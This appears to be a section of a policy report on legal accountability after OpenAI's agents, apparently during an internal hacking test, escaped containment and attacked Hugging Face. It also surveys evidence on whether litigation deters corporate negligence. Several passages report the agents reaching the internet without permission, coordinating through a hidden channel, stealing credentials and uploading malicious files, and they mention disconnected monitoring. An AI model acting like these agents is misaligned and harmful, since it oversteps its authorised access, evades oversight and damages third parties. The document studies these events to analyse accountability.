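No court or agency has publicly found that OpenAI violated its Preparedness Framework, the safety framework it publishes. OpenAI said in July that it would review the incident under the framework once its investigation was complete. To determine whether OpenAI complied, an outsider would need to compare the framework's commitments with records of what staff approved before each test.

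OpenAI may not have had to report the incident under SB 53. Nobody died or was injured, so the attack would probably count as a critical safety incident only if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. They did get around controls, but whether they deceived OpenAI is debatable. The law's exception for tests meant to provoke deception probably doesn't apply, since this test measured hacking. If OpenAI did file a report, California would keep it confidential.

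This uncertainty helps explain why the legal responses have relied mainly on older laws against hacking and misleading consumers. Those laws apply whether or not the company followed its own framework.

### Why Hugging Face's decision not to sue matters

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues identified the agency as the FBI in a letter. After OpenAI came forward, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent." A lack of malicious intent would make a prosecution difficult, because the main federal hacking law punishes intentional access to a computer, not carelessness.

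Delangue negotiated instead. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he met OpenAI's executives and asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defenses, and for details of the attack so that others could study them. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a program that lets defenders use its most capable hacking models.

Not suing was probably sensible for Hugging Face. It had to rebuild systems and replace credentials, but it found no tampering with the models it offers to the public, so its provable losses may be much smaller than $100 million. A suit would also have set it against one of the most important companies in its industry. But the exposure chain requires a lawsuit once someone has traced the harm, and here the victim with the strongest claim chose not to bring one. Without a suit, Hugging Face has no right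 to question OpenAI's staff under oath about the June 27 decision.

OpenAI could still be sued, because California's computer crime law gives a victim three years to file. A business with no commercial ties to OpenAI might have made a different choice about suing. A developer has less to fear from lawsuits the more its likely victims depend on its technology.

### The attorneys general step in

On August 3, the Republican attorneys general of 15 states wrote to Sam Altman. They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including those about how it discovered the intrusion, its internal investigation, earlier break-ins by its models, and staff complaints about safeguards during testing. They warned that failing to preserve these records could lead to sanctions for spoliation. They also told OpenAI not to punish employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct.

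The letter triggered OpenAI's duty to preserve evidence, if the attack had not already done so, but it did not oblige OpenAI to hand anything over. OpenAI evidently still had many records of the earlier warnings, since its August report reconstructs events from as early as May 8.

The attorneys general relied on public reporting, and some of their most serious allegations came from a Reuters story with unnamed sources. They alleged that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests and that employees struggled to keep up with the data from several simultaneous tests. Internal records could confirm or disprove both claims.

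They also asked OpenAI to stop this kind of hacking test until it could show that it could run one safely. A pause was reasonable after an escape, and OpenAI had already disabled the test on July 20. But a permanent halt would leave developers and governments knowing less about what a new model can do, and a criminal might find out first. Better containment would reduce the danger without losing that information.

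Alabama went further on August 24, when its attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena to investigate whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The subpoena is essentially a civil investigative demand. The 16 requests in the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) cover the safety measures in place during the test, any damage it caused, and every other time an OpenAI model broke into a computer or account.

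Two of the demands would be especially useful for enforcing an internal-use rule. One requires OpenAI to name every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and to produce the related documents. The other requires it to explain who destroyed any requested record that no longer exists, when and why. A plaintiff in an ordinary suit might take months to get that information.

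Asking for employees' names helps investigators identify whom to interview, but it also requires OpenAI to compile a list of its internal critics. Staff who raised a concern in confidence may not want to be on that list, and their colleagues may hesitate to raise concerns in the future. The attorneys general had at least demanded protection for whistleblowers first.

OpenAI had until September 14 to comply, according to Gizmodo (2026). It publicly promised to share its technical report with the relevant authorities and publish its findings, according to KQ2 (2026). Nothing it gave Alabama has become public. In Troutman Pepper Locke's *OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), Ashley Taylor, a lawyer at the firm, expected Alabama to share the answers with other states and look for material that could support a legal claim. Taylor also described the investigation as a message to the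 industry to be careful about containment. Other developers could take that message from the subpoena even if they never learn what OpenAI handed over.

### Florida asks a court to stop development

Florida was already suing OpenAI when the Hugging Face attack happened. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued on June 1 after opening an investigation and expanding it to consider possible criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The suit accuses the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, failing to warn users and creating a public nuisance. A federal judge later sent the case back to state court, ruling that the federal court had no jurisdiction over the state's consumer claims (Mealey's, 2026, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*).

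On September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). It would bar OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The motion cites the Hugging Face attack, the Australian incident, attempts to hack US government websites, and the Axios report from two days earlier.

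Florida's case doesn't easily cover internal testing, because the state has to show that OpenAI deceived or unfairly harmed consumers in Florida, and the Hugging Face agents ran inside the company and attacked another business. The state's best way to connect the two is probably through what OpenAI told the public about safety. If OpenAI described its models as well controlled while its staff were dealing with repeated break-ins, the state could use that to prove deception. To get an order before trial, the state would also normally have to show that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause harm that money can't repair.

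OpenAI responded that it would work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry. It had recently said it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The pause gives a judge less reason to intervene urgently, though OpenAI could end it at any time. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, lists Florida's request as still under deliberation.

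### A nonprofit sues over the attack

The first public suit directly about the attack came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit that OpenAI's agents had not hacked. LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, alleging that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and that roughly 700 took part in the attack. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that LASST also accuses the agents of stealing credentials and uploading malicious files.

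LASST says OpenAI violated California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. Only the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data can sue under that law, and LASST is neither. It therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Plaintiffs can use this law to challenge a company for breaking another law, even one they could not enforce directly.

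The plaintiff must still have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to respond to the attack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), when it allowed a doctors' association to sue because its staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy. The diverted time must have a purpose other than preparing the lawsuit, so OpenAI will probably ask what LASST's staff were doing between July and September.

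The hardest issue may be what OpenAI knew, because California's hacking law applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST alleges that the agents did so knowingly, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access either with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness." The central accusation, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, is that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards.

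OpenAI's report supports part of this. In May, staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission, and on June 27 they decided not to stop the test. But both warnings concerned activity that staff had spotted from inside OpenAI's network, and nothing published shows that anyone at the company knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. A careless decision to continue testing would not be enough to prove willful blindness, and LASST would probably have to show that someone suspected the agents were breaking into other companies' systems and deliberately avoided finding out.

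Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Without this law, OpenAI might have argued that no human chose to attack Hugging Face, so no human or company was responsible. LASST takes the opposite view in its complaint, writing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents."

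However, AB 316 does not make a developer liable for everything its AI does. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that someone else shares the blame. The plaintiff must still prove every part of its claim. OpenAI could therefore accept that its agents' independence is no excuse and still deny that it "knowingly" accessed anything. A negligence suit by Hugging Face would avoid this problem because it would require proof of carelessness rather than knowledge.

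LASST is asking for an injunction rather than damages, which the Unfair Competition Law doesn't provide. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers, or causing them to be accessed, without authorization, and from engaging in unlawful or unfair business practices. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Axios he hoped this would push the industry to change how it develops AI. Violating such an order could be punished as contempt of court, but the order would mostly repeat what the law already requires. OpenAI could also say that it never intends to break in anywhere. A more useful order might set specific conditions for tests, such as requiring OpenAI to stop a test whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission.

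OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit." No ruling had been reported by early December. If the case continues, it could reveal records that OpenAI has not published. In California's state courts, a plaintiff can usually request documents 10 days after serving the complaint, without waiting for a judge to decide whether the claim is valid. LASST's first requests would probably concern the June 27 decision, though a protective order could keep OpenAI's responses from the public.

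### Federal investigators and a broader suit

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the widest investigation. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection investigation that began in the summer. The FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

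Unlike LASST, the FTC doesn't have to show that it lost anything. It can demand records from several developers at once and compare them, which no single victim could do. But federal law keeps most of what it collects confidential during an investigation, so the public may learn nothing unless the agency files a case or announces a settlement.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but it generally can't fine a company for a first violation. It usually seeks a 20-year order, and can then ask for penalties of more than $50,000 for each breach. In past cases over poor data security, these orders have often required regular assessments by outsiders. A similar order could give regulators the independent checks on internal AI use that California and New York did not include in their laws. Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change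 how it designs its models.

In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits brought a broader suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Like LASST, they rely on California's law against unfair business practices, but they cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. A judge may be more reluctant to stop a whole industry than to restrict one kind of test after a known accident.

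### What has anyone forced into the open?

As far as is known, no court or agency has yet forced anyone to publicly disclose new facts about the Hugging Face attack. The main facts became public in other ways.

| How the facts came out | What the public learned |
|---|---|
| OpenAI volunteered them | Its models carried out the attack (July 21). The agents also used accounts at four other services, and OpenAI never meant to release the main model (July 28). Staff had seen warning signs since May (August 26) |
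| Outsiders found them | Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and reconstructed what the agents did. Reuters' sources described gaps in monitoring. Axios reported tens of thousands of further incidents under investigation |
| Company statements and press reports revealed them | OpenAI's agents also attacked RubyGems and Australian government websites |
| A court or agency compelled them | Nothing public by early December 2026 |

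The timing gives little support for the idea that OpenAI volunteered more information because it feared being legally compelled to. OpenAI promised its technical report by July 24, 10 days before the attorneys general wrote to it and a month before Alabama announced its subpoena. By then Hugging Face had announced the attack, reporters were asking questions and other technology executives wanted details. OpenAI's lawyers could have foreseen an investigation from the start, though, so legal risk may still have influenced the report.

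OpenAI's openness has also helped the plaintiffs. Florida's motion and LASST's complaint both draw on the company's own statements, and the June 27 decision is probably the best evidence that OpenAI had a chance to prevent the attack. Even if OpenAI had published less, it would have had to explain that decision to Alabama, whose subpoena covers all documents about the testing that led to the attack. An investigator who found the decision first would probably have judged the company more harshly, which is a reason for other developers not to respond by publishing less.

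It is too early to conclude that compulsion has failed. By early December, only about four and a half months had passed since the attack, and the Meltons' lawyer took about two years to uncover GM's hidden change to its ignition switch. Alabama and the FTC may already have records that answer the most important open questions, such as who saw the warning in May, why it went no further and whether anyone objected when the tests resumed on July 7.

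## Does the threat of litigation measurably change how firms behave?

OpenAI might have responded to the Hugging Face attack in the same way without the threat of legal action. One case can't settle this, because there is no comparable company that had the same accident and faced no legal threat. Researchers have found better comparisons in medicine, pollution and workplace safety, usually by studying legal changes that made some people harder to sue than others. Van Rooij and Brownlee (2021) reviewed this kind of evidence in *Does Tort Deter?* and called it inconclusive. But some of the reasons the studies disagree are fairly clear, and they help in judging how AI developers are likely to respond.

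### Hospitals after states capped damages

Medicine offers the most evidence, because mistakes are common and hospitals record them. Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped what patients could win in malpractice suits for pain, suffering and other losses without a market price. If the threat of a suit makes hospitals careful, hospitals in these states should have become less safe relative to those in the rest of the country.

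*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that the threat of malpractice lawsuits affects patient safety. It compared how rates of preventable injuries changed between 1999 and 2010 in five states that adopted caps on malpractice damages and 26 that did not. According to *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022), the study combined 22 measures of patient safety and estimated that caps led to 16 percent more preventable injuries. Malpractice payouts per doctor fell by 31 percent. The extra injuries usually weren't fatal and built up gradually, which may be why studies of death rates had missed them.

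Only five states adopted caps, all at about the same time, so something else could have made their hospitals less safe. The effect is also surprisingly large. Nora Freeman Engstrom, reviewing an earlier draft for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, noted that only about 2 percent of negligently injured patients sue. Insurance is widespread, and a doctor's premium rarely depends on that doctor's own record. Hospitals may bear the cost more directly, since many pay claims from their own funds.

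Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, studied a longer period, from 1979 to 2005, in which 25 states added or dropped a cap. They found almost no effect. They also examined the switch by 13 states and the District of Columbia from judging doctors by local custom to judging them by national standards. This switch raised the legal standard in places where care had been worse than the national average.

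| Measure of poor care | Effect of a damages cap (best estimate) | Effect of a cap (top of the 95 percent range) | Effect of a higher legal standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from selected conditions in hospital | +0.8% | +6.6% | −7.6% |
| Avoidable hospitalizations | +0.3% | +4.9% | −47.4% |
| Avoidable hospitalizations where doctors had little choice about admission | −0.5% | +4.3% | −54.5% |
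| Serious injuries to mothers in childbirth | −2.2% | +5.7% | −12.6% |
| Preventable complications of delivery | −1.2% | +6.9% | −40.3% |

Even the highest plausible effects of a cap in Frakes and Jena's study are well below 16 percent, but both teams could be right because they measured different outcomes. Zabinski and Black counted many kinds of hospital error, while Frakes and Jena counted errors only in childbirth and otherwise used broader measures, such as deaths, hospital admissions and cancer screening.

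Frakes and Jena attribute the contrast in their results to how malpractice law defines carelessness. Courts mostly ask whether a doctor did what other doctors do, so the threat of damages gives the profession little reason to improve on its usual practices. A higher standard gives doctors who fall short of it something specific to change. Care did not clearly get worse in states where the new standard was lower than local practice, so doctors may have responded to information about good care as much as to fear of a suit. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. When Frakes and Jena controlled for other trends in each state, the estimated fall in avoidable hospitalizations shrank from 47 to 22 percent, while the estimated fall in injuries to mothers grew from 13 to 29 percent.

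Another comparison is between patients who can sue their doctors and patients who can't. Active-duty members of the US military can't sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but their families can, and service members themselves can sue over treatment at civilian hospitals. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compares these groups and also uses closures of base hospitals, which moved patients from one group to the other. The sample covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013 (NBER, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued*, 2018). Spending on hospital patients who couldn't sue was about 5 percent lower, and they had 22 percent less diagnostic testing, with no measurable harm to their health. Service members are healthier than most patients, so extra tests might do more good for other patients. Still, the threat of a suit clearly changed what these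 doctors did, and it seems to have protected them legally without making their patients safer.

Reviews of research on medical malpractice lean toward little or no effect on safety. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no link between doctors' legal risk and the quality of care. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) drew on more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps on damages generally don't harm patients. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members benefit from caps, helped fund the second review.

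Needleman objects that a study can fail to find a statistically significant effect because the study is too small. That is a fair criticism of many of the studies, and Courtemanche and Garuccio acknowledge the problem. But Needleman also says that the estimates in all but one of the studies of legal reforms were consistent with weaker liability leading to worse care. This is hard to reconcile with Frakes and Jena, whose best estimates include effects in both directions. Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, suggest that results are also weak because doctors often don't know how exposed they are to liability, and so don't react when the law changes.

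### Companies that pollute

Companies with lawyers and accountants should notice changes in liability law more reliably than doctors do. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold some parent companies responsible for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Akey and Appel (2018), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared subsidiaries whose parents gained protection with others and found that the protection raised toxic emissions by 5 to 9 percent. The plants did not produce more, but they seem to have spent less on pollution-control equipment.

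This is probably the closest parallel to a developer that skips a safety assessment, because a company saved money on a precaution once it expected to pay less for the harm. The main weakness is that plants report their own emissions to the government. If legal protection also made plants more willing to report honestly, some of the increase would reflect more honest reporting rather than higher emissions.

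### Shareholder suits

Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states adopted "universal demand" laws. These laws require shareholders to ask the board to sue before they sue on the company's behalf, even where Delaware would excuse them from asking because the directors have conflicts of interest. Because states adopted the laws at different times, economists have used them to study subjects from patents to greenhouse gas emissions, which *Litigation pressure and pollution* examines.

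Some results suggest that shareholder suits discipline managers. *Governance by Litigation* (Appel) found that companies adopted more measures to protect managers from removal after states made these suits harder to bring. Other results suggest that the suits have drawbacks. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* (Lin, Liu and Manso, 2018) found that companies spent more on research and produced more valuable patents after the change, and *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) found that they also disclosed more. If fear of suits makes companies disclose less, it could undermine rules like SB 53 that rely on published commitments.

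All these findings assume that the laws reduced the threat of a suit, but Donelson, Kettell and colleagues (2022), in *The need to validate exogenous shocks*, found that the laws had no meaningful effect on the number of shareholder suits between 1996 and 2015. A law could still weaken deterrence without changing that number, if companies behaved worse and shareholders had more to sue over. However, Donelson and colleagues also found no sign that the laws changed aggressive accounting, executive pay or voluntary disclosure, which directly contradicts Bourveau, Lou and Wang.

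Until this dispute is resolved, these laws are poor evidence that shareholder suits change how companies behave, for better or worse. They would be an imperfect guide to Anthropic and OpenAI anyway, because both are incorporated in Delaware, which never adopted such a law.

### The fear of a press release

The evidence for publicity is stronger. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect less than 1 percent of workplaces a year. In 2009 OSHA's regional offices adopted a common policy of issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. An employer just above the cutoff paid about the same fine as one just below it but was much more likely to appear in the local newspaper.

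*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) used this cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine. After a press release about one workplace, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers. Serious accidents there also fell. The published version, summarized in the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), estimates that OSHA would need 210 inspections to prevent as many violations as one press release. The 2017 draft put the number at 40 or more, so both figures are best treated as rough.

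Publicity may have worked partly by reminding nearby employers of OSHA, since a manager who reads about a neighbor's fine may expect an inspection next. There is also good evidence that reputation mattered. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, company lawyers told a former director of OSHA that their clients feared the press release more than the fine. Starbucks dropped one supplier of flavorings a week after OSHA publicized its violations. Safety improved only in areas with strong unions, where workers could use the news to demand changes.

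Two studies from 2026 suggest that publicity and criticism also affect polluters. *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 87 prominent environmental suits against leading companies between 2002 and 2020. Other companies in the same narrow industry cut their toxic releases by 16.9 percent compared with companies in related industries. They may have feared a similar suit, but a scandal big enough to lead to a prominent suit could also bring new regulations or worry customers.

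Chen, Ke and Kuang (2026), in *Silencing Pollution*, studied laws that protect people from lawsuits meant to silence them. When states adopted these laws, companies' toxic emissions fell without a drop in economic activity. Companies apparently have more reason to limit pollution when they can't easily sue their critics, though states that protect critics may also be tightening their environmental policies.

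### Individuals who don't pay, and organizations that don't learn

The people inside a company may respond less to lawsuits than the company does. *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?* (Cardi, Penfield and Yoon, 2012) reports an experiment in which more than 700 first-year law students read short descriptions of risky behavior, with different legal consequences for different groups, and said how likely they would be to engage in it. The threat of criminal punishment made students much less willing to take the risk, but the threat of a damages suit had no significant effect. People with assets and a mortgage might be more cautious than students imagining a situation, who have nothing to lose, but first-year law students probably think about liability more than most engineers do.

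In *Incentivized Torts*, Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard (2021) ran laboratory experiments with real incentives and more than 200 participants. When several people shared liability for the same harm, some became more willing to cause it and preferred to act with as many others as possible. An AI accident could easily involve a developer, a software supplier and a careless victim, each hoping the others will pay most of the damages.

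Lawsuits can also improve safety by revealing what went wrong in an organization, even if nobody there feels threatened. The legal scholar Joanna Schwartz interviewed hospital risk managers and found that malpractice claims gave them useful information about patient safety. The Incidental Economist's *How malpractice suits might be a (small) quality-improvement tool* cautions that risk managers may overestimate how useful their own work with claims is.

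Police departments have made much less use of the suits against them. In *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence* (2010), Schwartz found that officials rarely had much useful information about suits over their own officers' conduct. The few departments that studied these suits learned of misconduct allegations that had not reached them in other ways. Schwartz later found that governments paid 99.98 percent of the money plaintiffs recovered in civil rights suits against police, so officers had little financial reason to worry about being sued.

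A developer could make the same mistake if its lawyers settled a claim without telling the safety team what they had learned. The company would pay for the accident, but the safety team would not get the information that might prevent another one.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how often the harm happens. A large hospital has preventable injuries every month, so its managers can tell whether safety is improving and whether payouts are rising, but a company that has never had a serious accident gets no such feedback.

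Insurance also affects how much the threat of litigation changes behavior. A doctor whose insurer pays the claim and whose premium stays the same loses mainly time and reputation. The parent companies that Akey and Appel studied stood to pay for cleanups themselves, and their subsidiaries' emissions changed when that risk fell. Insurance doesn't explain everything, since Zabinski and Black found a large effect in a heavily insured industry.

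The hardest factor to assess is whether anyone can see the conduct. Hospitals bill for the treatment of injuries, plants report their emissions, and inspectors write down safety violations. Researchers can measure deterrence only where such records exist, so their data would not include a breach that leaves only a log entry inside the company. The published estimates probably overstate how well the threat of a suit deters hidden breaches, because a company is less likely to fear a suit over something outsiders cannot see.

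### What carries over to AI developers

Nobody will be able to repeat these studies on serious AI accidents. Suppose the industry has one every 10 years, and a new liability law reduces the rate by 16 percent. A researcher would need more than 5,000 years of data from before the law, and as many from after it, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. Useful measurements will have to come from more frequent events, such as missed assessments or agents that escape their test environments.

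AI developers will probably respond more to the threat of litigation than doctors do. They employ lawyers who follow changes in the law, and there are so few developers that each hears within hours when another is sued. Ordinary negligence law also defers less to custom than malpractice law does, as the tugboat case showed, so the weak effects of damages caps on doctors may understate how much developers would respond.

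Frakes and Jena's results suggest that the content of a rule matters more than the size of the damages. An engineering manager who reads "no write access before the sabotage assessment" knows exactly what to do, while one who reads a promise to manage risk responsibly is left to follow what other developers do. SB 53 lets each company choose either kind of promise. However, some of the benefit in medicine may have come from informing doctors about better practices, whereas a developer already knows what its own framework requires.

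Developers may also respond as military doctors did, by doing more of whatever looks good in court. They could run extra tests that rarely find anything and write longer reports about them. Some of those tests might catch a real problem, but the medical evidence gives no reason to assume they would.

Publicity is the most promising mechanism, but in Johnson's study it depended on inspectors. OSHA found the violations and then told the newspapers, whereas no official routinely inspects a developer's internal use of AI. AI researchers can easily find other jobs, which may give them some of the leverage that unions gave workers in the study, but they can't use it over a breach they never hear about.

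Compliance is also a much heavier burden for an AI developer than for the plants. One of the plants that OSHA publicized, a poultry processor in Georgia, lacked standard guardrails and used flexible cords where it should have had fixed wiring. A neighboring plant could correct such faults in a few days. A developer that waits six weeks for an assessment could lose its lead over a competitor, so a similar fear of bad publicity would probably prevent far fewer breaches.

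### What OpenAI has changed since July

OpenAI is the best case so far for judging whether the threat of litigation changes how firms behave. It disabled its hacking test on July 20, two weeks before the attorneys general wrote to it. Any company would have had good reasons to do that without a legal threat.

By late September, OpenAI had also said it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It had already received Alabama's subpoena and was defending Florida's suit, so legal pressure may have contributed. But its own investigation had just shown that staff had misjudged several warnings, which could justify a pause by itself. Bad press and the prospect of stricter laws were further reasons.

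Counting incidents like those in Axios's September report won't easily show whether developers have become more careful. A developer that monitors its agents more closely will find more misbehavior, so its count could rise while its conduct improves. Researchers would need a measure that doesn't depend on how closely the company monitors itself, such as outsiders' reports of intrusions, but those would miss incidents that stayed inside the company.

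The suits themselves may provide better evidence. If the nonprofit LASST's suit over the attack reaches discovery, OpenAI's messages from August and September could show why executives chose to pause. A message weighing the pause against the risk of a lawsuit would be unusually direct evidence of deterrence. But executives usually discuss that risk with their lawyers, and privilege would probably keep those conversations secret.

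## Which breaches and harms does later enforcement fail to reach?

Studies of deterrence mostly cover harms that somebody noticed and could sue over. Many breaches of internal-use rules would never be noticed, or would leave nobody able to sue. Any step between a breach and its exposure can fail, even at a company that keeps perfect records.

### Breaches that hurt nobody

Later enforcement usually fails to reach a breach because the breach harmed no one. In the worked example, 98 of 100 breaches injure no one. A plaintiff suing for negligence has to prove an actual injury, and exposure to a risk generally doesn't count. In the February example, the other company had no claim until May, no matter how reckless the early write access was.

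Congress could not fully solve this by letting anyone sue over a breach. Federal courts require a plaintiff to have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The US Supreme Court allowed damages for the false alerts only to the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses. The rest had a false alert in the company's files, much as the February breach left a risky permission in a developer's system. The Court said a risk of future harm can justify an order to prevent that harm if it is imminent enough. But by the time an outsider heard about the missed assessment, the safety team would have finished it.

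State courts can be more generous about who may sue. Illinois lets people sue a company that collects their fingerprints without proper consent, even if they suffer no other harm. But early write access wrongs nobody in particular, so it has no such obvious plaintiff. California's Unfair Competition Law requires plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The nonprofit LASST says it spent money responding to the Hugging Face attack, but a group that doesn't know about a breach won't have spent anything responding to it.

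Even when no one has been injured, California's attorney general can seek a penalty when a developer violates its framework, and the Federal Trade Commission can act on a deceptive statement about safety, but both have to learn of the breach first. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, could help. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the July 2026 version required developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and three of its four definitions of an incident required no harm. Regulators would then learn of some near misses, but probably not of a late assessment that found nothing wrong.

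### Harms that nobody traces or sues over

Hugging Face could trace its attackers because they left behind stolen credentials and the name of an OpenAI server. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil says that AI accidents suit lawsuits better than climate change does, because a specific system harms specific people. This is probably true of break-ins. But if a developer's coding agent added a subtle flaw to widely used software and criminals exploited it a year later, the victims would blame the criminals. Even an expert might not be able to tell whether a person or a model wrote the faulty line, let alone which version of the model.

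Courts have occasionally relaxed the rules on causation. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy could not identify which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let them recover damages from several manufacturers in proportion to market share. Unlike those pills, AI models are not interchangeable, so a court would have less reason to hold a careful developer liable for a flaw that a careless competitor's model may have written.

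The plaintiff faces another problem when a criminal used the model to cause the damage, because the developer can argue that the criminal was the real cause. Courts sometimes hold a company liable for carelessly making a foreseeable crime easier, but states differ on when. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, an introduction for readers without legal training, covers both damage that people use models to inflict and damage that models inflict themselves.

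A harm can also be spread too thinly for anyone to pursue. If the flaw costs two million people $20 each, the total is $40 million, but no victim would hire a lawyer over $20. A class action can combine their claims. But negligence law generally doesn't compensate strangers for purely financial losses, so a shop that lost a day's sales because someone else's server failed might recover nothing.

Some victims can prove their case and still decline to sue, as Hugging Face has so far. Others have signed away their rights. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, says that developers use contracts with other businesses to disclaim responsibility and shift it to smaller companies. The most likely victim of internal use is the developer, for example when a model corrupts a training run. The developer can't sue itself and has strong reasons to keep the harm quiet.

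### Harms too large to pay for

Even a plaintiff who wins can collect only what the company has. Shavell's 1986 paper *The Judgment Proof Problem* analyzes this limit. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets runs a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. A $200 million precaution that halved that chance would be well worth buying, since it would prevent $500 million of expected harm. But the company can't lose more than $50 billion, so under strict liability the precaution would save it only $25 million, even if it were certain to be caught.

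Shavell showed that negligence does somewhat better than strict liability. Under negligence, a company that takes the required precaution owes nothing for an accident, so the precaution saves it its entire expected liability, here $50 million. The developer would therefore pay for a $40 million precaution under negligence but not under strict liability. It would not pay for the $200 million precaution under either rule.

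Weil pointed out in Noema that once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse it gets. In Weil's example, a safeguard that reduced the damage from $1 trillion to $100 billion would prevent 90 percent of the harm without saving the developer any money.

OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in 2025, but it might not be able to cover the claims from a major disaster, because the disaster would probably destroy much of that value. A developer could also run its riskiest tests in a subsidiary with few assets. This is a realistic worry, since industrial plants polluted more after the Supreme Court gave their parent companies better protection from cleanup costs.

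The most extreme harms would leave no court to hear a case, so the threat of a later lawsuit deters nobody. Weil calls these harms "practically non-compensable", and includes human extinction, the collapse of the legal system and damage too large for anyone to insure.

### When the judgment comes too late

A federal civil case that goes to trial typically takes about three years, and an appeal can add another year or more. A developer may replace its best model several times in that period, so a ruling that one safeguard was inadequate may concern a system that is no longer in use. Executives who expect AI to transform the economy within five years will also care little about a judgment that is six years away.

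The government can lose the right to seek a penalty if it acts too late. Federal agencies normally have five years to seek a civil fine, and in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013) the Supreme Court ruled that this period starts when the fraud occurs, not when the government discovers it. California may have as little as one year to seek a statutory penalty such as SB 53's. A company that hides a breach for long enough can therefore avoid the fine, though private plaintiffs often get extra time if they could not have known about their injury. Legislators could fix this with a small amendment that starts the period when the state learns of the breach.

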